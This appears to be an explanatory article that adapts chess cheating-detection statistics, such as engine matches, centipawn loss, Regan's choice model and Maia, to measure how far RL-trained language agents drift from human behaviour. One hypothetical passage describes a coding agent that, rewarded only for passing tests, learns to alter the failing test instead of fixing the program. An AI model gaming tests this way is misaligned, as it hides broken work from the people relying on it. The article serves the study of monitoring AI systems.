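# Using Chess Anti-Cheating Statistics to Detect When an AI Policy Stops Behaving Like a Human

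## Chess cheating, human behaviour and drift in trained models

Cheating detection in chess uses statistics to judge whether a person of a given strength would plausibly have found a player's moves without help. Chess programs now play far better than any human, so a player with a hidden phone can play moves that the world champion would miss. Investigators rarely find the phone, so they use the record of the games to estimate how probable each move was for an honest human with that player's rating, and how improbable the whole series is.

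A similar question arises for language agents, which are AI systems built on large language models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code or sending messages. An agent is first trained to imitate human writing. Its developers then train it further, largely by rewarding success, which gives it no particular reason to keep choosing as people do. Could the chess statistics show that it has stopped choosing as people do, and how far its choices have moved from theirs?

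A chess investigator asks whether a human received help from a machine. A trained AI agent is already known to be a machine, so the question is how far its behaviour has moved from a human's. In chess, the hypothesis that a player was honest is usually true, and a good test seldom rejects it by mistake. The hypothesis that an agent acts exactly as a person would is false for almost any agent, so a test with a large enough sample will always reject it. The size of the departure and its growth during training are therefore more informative than a yes-or-no verdict.

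### Engines, centipawns and ratings

A chess engine is a program that calculates which moves are strongest in a given position. The FAQ of Stockfish, a free engine that has led the rating lists for years, describes the basic method. The program tries each move, each reply and each answer to that reply, and scores the positions where these lines end. It then works backwards, assuming that White picks the highest score and Black the lowest. A game starts with 20 legal moves and later positions usually have more, so a complete search can get only eight or ten half-moves deep. Stockfish gets much further by discarding most branches early. At high depths, version 15.1 follows only about 1.5 moves per half-move on average, so it sometimes overlooks a short checkmate.

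Engines give their values in pawns or in hundredths of a pawn, called centipawns. A value of +1.50, or 150 centipawns, means that the player to move has an advantage worth a pawn and a half (Regan, 2024, *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*). Kenneth Regan is a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo whom Time describes as the chess world's go-to independent expert on cheating. If the best move keeps an advantage of +0.60 and the player chooses one that leaves +0.25, the choice has a centipawn loss of 35.

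Stockfish's developers have tied their evaluation scale to results, so that +1.00 now means a 50% chance of winning. They fitted the curve to games Stockfish played against itself, so the scale measures a move's value only to a player who will follow it up as an engine would. A weak player who copies a few engine moves may set up a brilliant attack and then squander it, according to an article in The Conversation.

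Elo ratings measure the strength of players rather than moves. They take their name from Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, and they rest on a formula for the expected score E of a player whose rating exceeds the opponent's by D points:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5, while a player rated 200 points higher has an expected score of E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. After each game, a player's rating changes by the difference between the actual and expected scores, times a multiplier. The multiplier is 10 for top players, so the 200-point favourite gains 10 × (1 − 0.76) = 2.4 points by winning and drops 7.6 by losing. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players in the same pool.

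Regan puts an adult beginner near 600 on the human rating scale and a master between 2200 and 2400. The best players are rated close to 2800. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) has Magnus Carlsen leading the December list of FIDE, the international chess federation, with 2804, and the next two players 12 points behind. Regan gives Stockfish 16 a rating of 3544, which is 740 points above Carlsen's. Engines get their ratings by playing other engines, so the two ratings are only roughly comparable, but on a shared scale that gap would earn Carlsen 1.4 points from 100 games. According to Stockfish's FAQ, a human would have to play an engine long enough to collect a handful of wins and draws before it could be placed properly on the human scale.

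### What secret help leaves in the moves

A single move proves very little, because the engine's first choice is often also the obvious one, such as recapturing a piece. The evidence builds up over many moves. Players of a given rating agree with an engine at a fairly steady rate and lose a fairly steady number of centipawns per move, and secret help raises their agreement rate and reduces their losses. Regan's model turns this into probabilities, which he described to The Spectrum, the student newspaper at Buffalo, as those "of a person of a certain rating" choosing the engine's top moves in a given position. Chess.com, the largest chess website, keeps the details of its system secret but describes its core similarly, as a model of the probability that a human would match an engine's top choices.

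*How to Catch a Chess Cheater*, a profile of Regan, describes the engine's role in this procedure as that of an all-knowing referee that ranks every legal move better than any human could. The engine need not be the program that the cheat consulted, and *Cheating at chess not again*, a 2022 blog post, stresses that Regan's model does not depend on identifying that program. The post also mentions ideas from his work with students for measuring departure from human predictability without reference to any program. Those ideas come closest to what a test of a language agent would need, since the agent has no outside program guiding its choices that it could be compared with.

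Playing well and playing like a human are also separate properties, though they go together in most cheating cases. Regan recounts a 2012 trial in which former world champion Garry Kasparov distinguished five games by human masters at the 2200 level from five by engines weakened to that level. The trial was small, but strength was equal by design, so Kasparov must have recognised the engines by something other than strength.

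### From imitation to reward

In machine learning, a policy is the rule, usually probabilistic, by which a player or an AI system chooses an action in a given situation. The term was used for board games before language agents existed. DeepMind (2017) describes the "policy network" in early versions of AlphaGo, its Go program, as the part that selects the next move. The company first trained that network to predict human experts' moves and then refined it by reinforcement learning (RL), which makes actions more likely when they lead to higher reward, in this case for winning the game.

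Training a model to imitate humans and training it by RL can produce different play. In one game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players, the program's 37th move was one that its own model of human play gave a probability of one in 10,000. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, later compared the two kinds of training directly. One network was trained to predict expert moves, and another, AlphaGo Zero, was trained by RL alone, starting from random play. The first network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within a day of training, and the researchers suggested that its strategy might be "qualitatively different to human play". Where human practice is already good, a policy trained by RL still shares much of it. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard human corner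 sequences during training, and only later came to prefer variations that nobody had known.

Language models go through the same two phases in the same order as the early AlphaGo. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, and it is a kind of policy whose actions are words. Post-training is everything that comes afterwards: instruction tuning, which teaches the model to follow requests from examples, and RL in several forms. Developers usually add a brake to the RL, a charge for moving away from an earlier policy. They measure the distance by the KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the two policies' probabilities for an action, taken over the actions of the new one. If β is the weight of the charge and the earlier policy stays fixed, the best policy in each situation follows a simple rule:

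new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose a coding agent's program fails a test. People in this situation repair the program 70% of the time, ask a colleague 25% of the time, and alter the test so that it passes 5% of the time, and the base model reproduces these shares. The grader checks only whether the test passes, so repairing earns 0.6 on average, asking earns 0 and altering the test earns 1. With β at 0.2, training changes the shares to 65%, 1% and 34%. With β at 0.1, the agent alters the test 80% of the time and almost never asks. People take all three actions, so one altered test is weak evidence of drift, just as one engine move is weak evidence of cheating. The departure from human behaviour appears only in the frequencies.

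Real training can use a much weaker KL penalty. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied RL to a base model without first training it on human demonstrations. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and a program checked the results and the format. Each answer then counted in training according to its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right answer counts for about +1.7 and each wrong one for about −0.6. The company deliberately did not score answers on how a person would have reached them, arguing that copying human thought rules out "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". The weight on the KL penalty was 0.001, and every 400 steps the developers replaced the reference policy with the latest one, so the reference moved with the model over 10,400 steps.

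Accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The written reasoning grew longer and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single answer. For the version meant for general use, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. This made the text easier to read but the results slightly worse.

Rewarding a policy for human approval can also move it away from human behaviour, because people approve of conduct that they do not always practise. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) argue that post-training teaches models the cooperative, fair behaviour people endorse, whereas people in repeated games also bluff and retaliate. But in one-shot games and simple lotteries, where people stay nearer to the textbook answer, the post-trained models predicted human choices better than their base models did.

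Drift is a change in a policy that makes its choices less like those people make in the same situations. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found drift in three model families by comparing the models' answers in psychology experiments with people's. A base model imitates both good and bad writers, so training that makes it act more like a skilled person changes the policy but is not drift. A policy also may not move steadily in one direction during training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes DeepSeek-R1's training as alternating between RL and supervised training, with one supervised round using about 800,000 samples. Because the direction can change between stages, a measurement of the finished model gives only the net change.

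### Where the parallel holds and where it is weak

Chess and the language agent line up as follows.

| Chess | Language agent | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Situation: the task, the tools and everything that has happened so far | Fair, though situations are longer and seldom recur exactly |
| Legal moves | Available actions | **Weak**: the agent writes free text, and someone must sort it into actions |
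| Engine value of a move | Reward | **Weak**: reward often comes only at the end of a task, and many tasks have no reliable score |
| Elo rating | Ability level | **Weak**: no single scale covers all tasks, and an agent may exceed every human on some |
| Honest play by people of that rating | Human reference: the probability of each action for a human in that situation | **Weak**: records of people doing the agent's tasks are scarce |

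A test on an agent therefore has to begin by finding decision points, where the agent chooses among actions that an observer can tell apart. The failing test in the invented case is a decision point with three possible actions, but most of what an agent writes does not divide so clearly into distinct actions.

The mismatch in the reward row is more basic than missing scores. A chess engine independently evaluates every legal move, and an unaided player has no direct access to those evaluations. The agent, however, was trained to increase its reward. Unexpectedly accurate play is suspicious in chess, but an agent that earns a lot of reward has done what its developers wanted, possibly by thoroughly human means. A test that measures only the quality of choices therefore cannot distinguish drift from skill. It must also compare those choices with what people of similar skill would have chosen,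 and no such people exist for an agent that outperforms everyone.

Chess has an unusual amount of this kind of knowledge. Regan (2023), in *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, fitted his model to all the available in-person games at slow time controls from 2010 to 2019 in which both players were rated within 10 points of a marker. The markers were set every 25 points from 1025 to 2825, with a wider selection at both ends. Each game came with a complete list of moves and a rating for each player. Records of people repairing software or answering customers' letters rarely include every option the person had and almost never include a rating.

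## Counting engine matches and measuring centipawn loss

Regan turns such records into evidence in two stages. A quick screening compares a player's totals with the average for that rating. A slower full test then estimates what people of that rating would have played in the same positions. FIDE uses both stages, and its *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) currently approve no other statistical method.

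### Screening against the average player

Screening needs only the moves, the player's rating and an engine. In *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, Regan describes a fixed routine that covers turns 9 to 60 of every game by default. The engine analyses every position in the same way, long enough for its top move to settle but not much longer than a cheat could plausibly have waited for an answer. The software then calculates the move-matching rate, which is how often the player's move is the engine's first choice, and the player's average centipawn loss.

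Honest players rated 1400 match the engine on about 39% of their moves, those rated 2100 on about 50%, and those rated 2800 on about 61%. This range is narrow, given that a 2800 player would beat a 1400 player in practically every game. It is narrow partly because some moves are obvious. Regan estimates that if everybody finds the best move in a fifth of all positions, the match rate in the other positions runs from almost 25% to a little over 50%.

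An extra 100 rating points therefore bring only about 1.6 more matches per 100 moves, a difference that chance can easily hide. If a player is expected to match half of the 30 counted moves in a single game, the number of matches has a standard deviation of √(30 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 2.7 moves. That is 9 percentage points of match rate, about the expected gap between players rated 2100 and 2700. For screening, Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, prefers at least 100 moves, usually from four games.

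The screening report converts each player's results to a Raw Outlier Index (ROI), which is scaled like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. The mean is 50 and the standard deviation 5, whatever the player's rating. Regan labels 65 an amber alert, 70 orange and 75 red. He chose the coin scale over the usual z-score, the distance from the expected value in standard deviations, partly to remind officials that screening is not a judgment. Honest players do sometimes produce outliers. In 2023 he found an ROI of 75 for a player rated in the 1400s who had scored four points out of nine.

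Suppose that a player who should match half the time matches the engine on 124 of 200 moves. The expected number is 100 and the variance is 200 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50, so

z = (124 − 100) / √50 ≈ 3.4

Honest play would produce a score at least that high about once in 2,900 samples. The match count alone would give an ROI of 67, which is an amber alert.

Now suppose the full test finds the positions unusually forcing. In 56 of them, players of this rating would find the best move 90% of the time, and in the other 144 they would find it 40% of the time. The expected number of matches rises to 56 × 0.9 + 144 × 0.4 = 108. The variance falls to about 40 because players' moves are more predictable in nearly forced positions.

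z = (124 − 108) / √40 ≈ 2.5

About one in 175 honest samples scores that high. The smaller variance alone would have raised the player's score, since an excess of 24 matches would now be 3.8 standard deviations, but the higher expectation lowers it by more. Regan says the full test most often finds that the player's positions were more clear-cut than usual, and the score drops, often into the normal range.

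### From engine values to the probability of a move

For the full test, the engine has to evaluate all the reasonable moves in each position, which takes hours per game. A choice model then converts these values into the probability that a player of a given skill picks each move. In *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, Regan (2024) compares his model with earlier economic models of how people choose among options, including one where the options were ways of getting to downtown San Francisco and their values depended on time and cost. Regan's model uses only the engine's values and a few numbers for the player's skill. It doesn't represent the pieces or the board, so it could in principle describe a language agent's choices too, if somebody could supply a value for every action.

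The main input is a move's centipawn loss, written d and given in pawns. Regan scales the losses because players are less careful with half a pawn when they are already winning easily. *Article on Fair Play*, from the British team league 4NCL, explains that the scaling makes differences in uneven positions count for less. For example, a simple logarithmic scale might divide each small increment of loss by one plus the size of the advantage at that point. A slip from +0.50 to equality would then count as 0.41, and a slip from +3.50 to +3.00 would count as only 0.12.

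In its simpler form, the model gives move i the probability

p_i = p_1 × exp(−(d_i / s)^c)

where p_1 is the probability of the engine's first choice, and all the probabilities must add up to 1. The number s is the player's sensitivity. A smaller s is better, because it magnifies small losses and so describes a player who can tell slightly inferior moves from the best one. The number c is the player's consistency. A larger c is also better, because it makes costly blunders rarer. A move with a loss of exactly s is always 37% as likely as the best move, whatever the value of c.

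Take a position with three reasonable moves, whose losses are 0, 0.10 and 0.50, and a player with s = 0.10 and c = 0.5. The moves get these weights:

- best move: exp(0) = 1
- second move: exp(−√1) = 0.368
- third move: exp(−√5) = 0.107

The weights add up to 1.475. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 0.68, 0.25 and 0.07. If the player's sensitivity improves to s = 0.05, they become 0.78, 0.19 and 0.03. If instead c doubles to 1, they become 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005, so the third move becomes very unlikely and the second slightly more likely.

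Regan prefers a variant that takes logarithms twice:

log(1/p_i) = log(1/p_1) × exp((d_i / s)^c)

Each probability is now a power of p_1 instead of a multiple of it. In the three-move position, the second move's probability is p_1 to the power 2.72 and the third's is p_1 to the power 9.36. There is no simple formula for p_1, but trial and error quickly finds the value that makes the three probabilities add up to 1.

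| Move | Loss d | Simple model | Double-logarithmic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

His reason is that, after fitting, the simple model grossly underestimates how often people play the engine's second and third choices, while the double-logarithmic model underestimates this only slightly.

For each rating, Regan adjusts s and c until the model's expected number of matches and expected total loss equal the actual totals in his training games. Maximum likelihood, a more standard method, would minimise the players' total surprisal, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the moves played. Regan notes in *Statistics and Analytics in Chess* (2013) that this method did poorly.

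*How to Catch a Chess Cheater* gives values from about that time: s = 0.082 and c = 0.515 for a rating of 2700, and s = 0.154 and c = 0.455 for 1900. With these values, the double-logarithmic formula gives the 2700 player probabilities of 68%, 31% and just under 1% for the three moves above, and the 1900 player 61%, 32% and over 6%. The two players find the best move almost equally often, but the weaker one plays the bad move about eight times as often, so a test that only counted matches would miss most of the difference between them.

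### Expected totals and z-scores

Regan compares his model to a 1,000-sided die. Each move takes up as many faces as its probability earns, and the player rolls once per turn. Expected totals and variances follow from sums over the turns t:

expected matches = Σ p_1,t

variance of matches = Σ p_1,t (1 − p_1,t)

expected loss = Σ L_t, where L_t = Σ p_i,t d_i,t over the moves i available at turn t

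variance of loss = Σ (Σ p_i,t d_i,t² − L_t²)

With the simple model's probabilities, the three-move position contributes 0.68 expected matches with a variance of 0.22, and an expected loss of 0.061 with a variance of 0.017. A hundred positions like it would give 67.8 expected matches with a standard deviation of 4.7, and an expected total loss of 6.1 with a standard deviation of 1.3. Suppose that the player chooses the best move 78 times, the second 18 times and the third 4 times. The total loss is 18 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.50 = 3.8, so

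z for matches = (78 − 67.8) / 4.7 ≈ 2.2

z for loss = (6.1 − 3.8) / 1.3 ≈ 1.8

The second subtraction is reversed so that accurate play gives a positive score in both tests. An anti-cheating test needs to detect only play that is too good, but a language agent's choices could become better or worse than people's, so a test of drift would have to detect either.

Regan's third test gives credit for any move that ties for the engine's highest value. Between 8% and 10% of positions have more than one such move. The engine lists one of them first, and a player who picks another gets no credit for a match, even though the move is equally good. FIDE combines the scores for matches, equal-value moves and scaled loss into one overall z-score.

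The combined score has to account for how much the tests overlap. In the 100-position example, the scores for matches and loss have a correlation of 0.68, because every best move raises both. Treating them as independent would give a combined score of (2.2 + 1.8) / √2, or about 2.8. Allowing for the correlation lowers this to 2.2, no higher than the match score alone.

The moves of a game are not independent either. A player who has understood a position will probably also find the next move, so real totals vary more than totals from rolling a die. Regan therefore lowers the z-scores by 10% to 15%, which would reduce the z-score in the 200-move example from 2.5 to about 2.2. He sets the correction by drawing millions of random samples from his training games, and checks that the scores of artificial "Frankenstein players" follow the normal curve at every rating.

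The best-known early use of the test was on the games of Borislav Ivanov, a Bulgarian rated barely 2200 who beat four grandmasters at a tournament in Croatia in December 2012. Bloggers posted counts of his engine matches but did not persuade the Bulgarian federation to act. *How to Catch a Chess Cheater* reports that Regan's test gave a z-score of 5.09, a result with less than one chance in five million under honest play. Ivanov had also refused to let officials inspect his shoes, and the federation suspended him for four months.

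All these expectations depend on the player's rating. If a player is 200 points stronger than their official rating, as a fast-improving child may be, their true match rate is about 3 percentage points higher than expected. Over 200 moves, that adds 6 matches, which is less than one standard deviation. Over 7,500 moves, or roughly 300 online games, it adds 225 matches, which is more than five standard deviations, so an honest player looks like a blatant cheat. Regan points out that this error grows in proportion to the number of moves, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. He has validated his formulas on samples of 4, 9 and 16 games, and he corrects the ratings of young players himself. A test of a language agent could easily use far more decisions than those samples contain, so a small error in the human reference would eventually dominate the result.

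### Turning moves into a rating

Regan also uses the model in reverse, to estimate a rating from a player's moves. He searches for the s and c that reproduce the player's actual engine matches and centipawn loss, then looks up which rating normally goes with those values. The result, called an Intrinsic Performance Rating (IPR), estimates skill on the Elo scale regardless of who won.

Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal, both world champions, shared first place in a tournament in Montreal in 1979 with 12 points each from 18 games. Tal matched the engine on 61.6% of moves, the highest rate in the event, and Karpov on 49.9%, the lowest. Their positions explain about half of that gap. Regan's model expected 56.8% from Tal and only 51.0% from Karpov. His later fit with a newer engine gave these values:

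| Player | Official rating | s | c | IPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpov | 2705 | 0.01558 | 0.30702 | 2625 ± 155 |
| Tal | 2615 | 0.02623 | 0.36474 | 2730 ± 185 |

Karpov has the better sensitivity and Tal the better consistency. Regan reads this as a difference in style, with Karpov noticing small advantages and Tal surviving wild tactical positions. The IPRs reverse the order of the official ratings, but their ranges overlap too much to show who played better. Pooling the whole tournament narrows the range to 2575 ± 50, which just includes the players' average rating of 2621.

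The values of s are also far smaller than the 0.082 in the earlier table for a player rated 2700, although Karpov's official rating was almost the same. Values of s can therefore be compared only when they come from the same version of the model and the same engine.

Regan said in the magazine profile that "the IPR does not have forensic standing". An IPR based on a few moves is like a grade on an exam with very few questions, while the z-score can rely on the many games used to set expectations for each rating. An IPR computed repeatedly during an agent's training would track the agent's skill but not its drift.

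### Why raw counts mislead

People who suspect a cheat often run the games through an engine and look for a high match rate or a low average loss. A fixed limit on either fails because the positions can affect these figures more than the player's skill does. In Regan's 2013 figures, the average match rate rose from 45.8% at a rating of 2000 to 57.8% at 2800, a difference of 12 points. Yet he expected a player rated 2700 to match on 64.0% of moves in positions from the Lone Pine tournaments in California, and on less than 47% in positions from a contest between engines. Players with high match rates may also be doing badly. Grandmaster Le Quang Liem matched 69.1% at a tournament in 2012 and scored 3.5 points out of 9.

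Average loss has the same weakness. In a quiet, level endgame, nearly every move keeps the balance, so even a weak player may have almost no centipawn loss. In a won position, a player may choose a slower way to win and record a large loss. Regan's early training sets excluded all moves made with one side more than three pawns ahead, as well as repeated positions and the first eight moves of each game.

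Regan cuts the opening because players know it by heart. Professionals use engines at home to find new ideas and traps, and memorise the results. This is normal and legal preparation, as he explains in the Los Angeles Times' *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human play* (2022). A count that covers these moves would include engine help from before the game. A fixed cut at turn 9 is only approximate, since preparation can go much deeper, and the full test removes known opening moves more carefully.

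The accusation that started Regan's work had most of these problems. In September 2006, during the world championship match between Veselin Topalov and Vladimir Kramnik, Topalov's team accused Kramnik of consulting an engine in a private bathroom. Kramnik forfeited the fifth game in protest. On 4 October, Topalov's manager, Silvio Danailov, published a count of how often Kramnik's moves matched the first choice of the engine Fritz 9. ChessBase's *Silvio Danailov accuses Kramnik of using Fritz 9* (2006) reproduces the figures: 63%, 87%, 86%, 75% and 78% in the five games played by then, and 78% overall.

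The overall figure is an average of the five percentages, so a game with 18 counted moves has as much weight as one with 65. ChessBase noted that Danailov's totals came to 165 matches in 215 moves, or 76.7%, and that the third game had 28 moves after the opening, not the 46 in the letter. If 24 of those 28 matched, as Regan believes Danailov meant, the total is 149 of 197, or 75.6%.

These slips changed little. More importantly, the letter did not state how long Fritz had run on each move or in which mode, how many of Kramnik's moves were forced, or how often top grandmasters match Fritz anyway. Regan spent many hours repeating the analysis and reported the results in the University at Buffalo's *Testing Team Topalov's Claims of Cheating at Chess*. He confirmed a match rate of about 85% in the second game but judged 25 of Kramnik's 46 counted moves to be basically forced.

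A rough calculation shows how much the forced moves matter. If a player of Kramnik's class matched the engine on 57% of all moves, we would expect about 26 matches in 46 moves, and Danailov's count of 40 would give a z-score of 4.1. If instead such a player matched on 95% of the 25 forced moves and half of the other 21, we would expect about 34 matches, and the z-score would fall to 2.3. This game was also the most suspicious of the five, and the chance that at least one of five honest games would reach 2.3 is about 6%.

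Regan could not reproduce the claim for the third game at all. He estimated that any single run of Fritz had less than a 2% chance of giving Danailov's rate, and in his own run Topalov matched the engine more often than Kramnik did. He concluded that there was no determinative statistical evidence of cheating, but noted that this did not prove that no cheating occurred. Kramnik has since made cheating accusations himself, and ABC News' *Chess federation suspends former world champion who accused Naroditsky of cheating* (2026) reports that FIDE has suspended him for at least a year.

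A match rate also depends on how deep the engine searches, because its first choice often changes as it goes deeper, especially early in the search. An accuser watching the screen may count a match if the player's move comes top at any moment, which Regan considers a form of confirmation bias. In the University at Buffalo's *Testing Rationale and Methodology*, he writes that deciding whether a move matches requires a search about as deep as a cheat could have run, while deciding how good the move was requires the deepest search available.

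An engine that reports only its best line searches deeper in the same time but gives no values for the alternatives. Acher and Esnault used this single-line mode to analyse 270 million positions with Stockfish in *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* (2016). At about six seconds a position, one computer would have needed 50 years. Their results can be used to count engine matches on a huge scale, but a choice model also needs values for the moves the player rejected. By 2013 Regan had analysed over 20 million moves in single-line mode, but only about a million with up to 50 alternatives each.

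Barnes and Hernandez-Castro (2015), in *On the limits of engine analysis for cheating detection in chess*, showed that the usual measures have no single definitive value for a given game. The figures change with search depth, and they can change even between identical runs if the engine uses several processor threads, because the threads do not always finish in the same order. Others can therefore check a published match rate only if it is reported with the engine's version, depth and settings.

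Their main experiment tested how often honest games look like cheating. They took games in which engine help was impossible or very unlikely and searched them for the most engine-like play. Their measures appear on the University of Kent's software page, *A UCI-based Chess Game Analyser*. The coincidence value is the share of moves outside known opening theory that the engine rates as highly as its first choice. The average error is the mean centipawn loss across all moves outside opening theory.

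*Automatic detection of cheating*, by the chess blogger brabo (2015), summarises how researchers analysed 70,000 games from before 1950 and 50,000 from between 1950 and 2005. They started with a shallow search, then analysed the most suspicious games again more deeply, until about 250 remained for the deepest search. Several of those were nearly perfect. In 1857 the American champion Paul Morphy left known theory and played ten moves in a row that the engine could not improve. Max Weiss played 26 such moves in a row in a game he won in New York in 1889.

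Barnes and Hernandez-Castro concluded that a search for cheats could produce many false positives, and that the moves of a single game are unsafe as evidence. They are right about single games, but the Weiss game is less remarkable than it looks. If a good player has a 70% chance of equalling the engine's value on each move, the chance of doing so 26 times in a row is about one in 11,000. The collection contained 240,000 performances, since each game has two players, so around 20 such runs would be unsurprising if the games were long enough. The researchers deliberately looked for the most extreme cases, and an accuser who searches a large database does the same unintentionally.

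The same thing happens within one player's games. Someone who matches the engine half the time, independently on each move, has about a 9% chance of matching ten times in a row somewhere in 200 moves, and forced sequences make such runs more common. A tournament of nine games contains 45 possible stretches of one or more consecutive games, so an accuser who picks the worst stretch has in effect run 45 tests. A z-score of 3 or higher occurs by chance about once in 741 tests, but the standard, cautious correction multiplies that probability by 45, raising it to 6%. Regan's screening avoids much of this problem by fixing the range of turns in advance and using whole games. It does not prevent someone from choosing the games afterwards, and he lists such cherry-picking among the hardest questions in his field. But a cheat may have used an engine in only some rounds, and averaging over all nine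 would dilute the evidence.

Even when the positions, engine and sample are controlled, these tests still mainly measure move quality. The basic choice model gives two moves with the same loss the same probability, although people may play one constantly and hardly ever notice the other. Regan has partly corrected this by tracking how a move's value changes as the engine searches deeper, because people often choose moves that look good at first but fail later. With that addition, the model predicts that an inferior move will be more popular than the best one in about 15% of positions, and it predicts people's moves correctly 2 to 3 percentage points more often. Models that learn directly from human games can capture much more of what people overlook. If a test doesn't account for what people overlook, an agent could pass it while making mistakes that no person would make, as long as they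 were no more frequent or serious than human ones.

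## Testing moves against models of human players at a given rating

A model of human play takes a chess position and a player's rating, and returns a probability for every legal move. Regan's choice model derives these probabilities from engine values, while newer models learn them from millions of recorded games. Developers of the newer models mostly wanted better teaching tools and sparring partners that play more like humans, but the probabilities can also be used in three tests of whether a series of moves came from a person of a given rating.

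### From nine models to one

Before these models existed, the usual way to imitate a weak player was to limit how far an engine searches. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested this approach on games from Lichess, a free chess website. Stronger versions of Stockfish predicted the moves of almost all players better than weaker versions did, even when the players were weak. A weakened engine makes different mistakes from the ones people make. The researchers then trained nine neural networks, together called Maia, on human games from nine rating ranges between 1100 and 1900. Each network predicted moves best for players rated near those it had learned from.

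Because the nine Maia networks learned separately, their predictions could change erratically from one rating to the next. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as input, sorted into 11 groups. One would expect the predicted probability of the correct move to rise steadily with the rating. It did so in 1% of positions with Maia and 27% with Maia-2.

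*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, a model that treats a game as a text whose words are moves. Allie also predicts how long a person would think and when they would resign. It receives a player's rating as a blend of two learned codes, one for 500 and one for 3000, so the rating can be set anywhere between them. A rating of 1750 uses equal parts of each. An optional search looks further ahead in positions where people would think longer.

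Maia-3 uses a similar blend and also takes the seven previous positions as input. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the older models on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Human-move accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (nearest of nine) | 2020 | 92 million | 51.6% |
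| Maia-2 | 2024 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie | 2024 | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 2024 | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 2026 | 79 million | 57.1% |

Human-move accuracy is the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the person played. The papers call it "move-matching accuracy", but it doesn't involve matching an engine's moves. Maia-2 may have scored lower partly because Tang and colleagues trained it on slower games than those in the test. GPT-3.5, a general language model, predicted 53.7% of the moves.

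No model will predict human moves with close to 100% accuracy, because the same person may choose different moves in the same position. Monroe and colleagues suspect that accuracy for weak and average players has almost reached its ceiling, at around 50%. Maia-3 improved most on very strong players, predicting their moves up to 5 percentage points more accurately than earlier models without search.

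*Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) measured how much a model gains from knowing more than the position and the ratings. Otter predicted 47.61% of moves from the position and ratings alone. Adding the last 20 moves of the game raised this by 5.24 percentage points, and adding the clock raised it another 2.38, to 55.23%. Kumar S concludes that earlier models were limited mainly by ignoring the history, but Otter's position-only version was probably just weak, since Maia-2 also ignores the history and reached 53.25% in its developers' tests. In Monroe and colleagues' comparison, the history added only 1.4 points, mostly at low ratings. The gain from the clock is more interesting for cheating detection, because a test that ignores time pressure may flag a rushed mistake as odd behaviour.

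Giving the model a game's earlier moves can also weaken a cheating test. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports that a language model trained on chess games learned to estimate the players' skill, apparently because this helps it predict their moves. If a weak player suddenly starts playing engine moves, a model given those moves may raise its estimate of the player's skill and assign the next engine move a higher probability, making it look less suspicious. A second test with a model given only the current position would guard against this.

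### What the rating setting changes

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined whether setting Maia-2 to a low rating removes chess knowledge or only changes how the network uses it. They collected more than a million positions where Maia-2 blunders at a low rating setting but finds the best move at a high one. They then trained simple classifiers to determine 172 facts about the board, such as whether a piece is under threat, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly varied with the rating setting.

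For each of 71 of these concepts, the researchers then separately retrained only the last layer, which turns the internal activity into move probabilities. On new positions, the share of best moves in the lowest rating band rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The internal activity at the low setting therefore still contained the information needed for the better move.

Maia-2 can still serve as a model of weak players if its probabilities match how often weak players actually choose each move. However, a rating estimated from moves describes only the observed play, and a policy that plays like a person rated 1100 may be capable of much more. Jiao and colleagues point out that their experiments don't show whether language models imitate novices in the same way.

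### Estimating the rating from the moves

Let p_r(m) be the probability that a human rated r plays move m in a given position. The simplest test looks for the rating that makes the player's actual moves m_1, m_2 and so on most likely:

r̂ = the value of r that maximises ℓ(r) = Σ log p_r(m_t)

It then compares r̂ with the player's known rating, r_0. The quantity D = 2 × (ℓ(r̂) − ℓ(r_0)) measures how much better r̂ fits the moves than r_0 does. For an honest player and a long series of moves, the square root of D behaves roughly like the absolute value of a z-score.

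Suppose that 100 positions each contain one difficult move, which players find 30% of the time if they are rated 1500, 40% if rated 1900 and 50% if rated 2300. One player rated 1500 finds it in 40 of the positions. With natural logarithms, ℓ is −69.6 for a rating of 1500, −67.3 for 1900 and −69.3 for 2300. The estimate is therefore 1900, but D is only 4.5 and its square root is 2.1. About 3% of honest players rated 1500 would end up at least this far from their true rating in either direction.

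In most real positions, a player's move is weaker evidence of their rating than it is in these. Tang and colleagues found that changing the player's own rating in Maia-2 altered the predicted move in at most 22% of positions. The move probabilities can shift even when the predicted move stays the same, but nearby ratings remain hard to tell apart.

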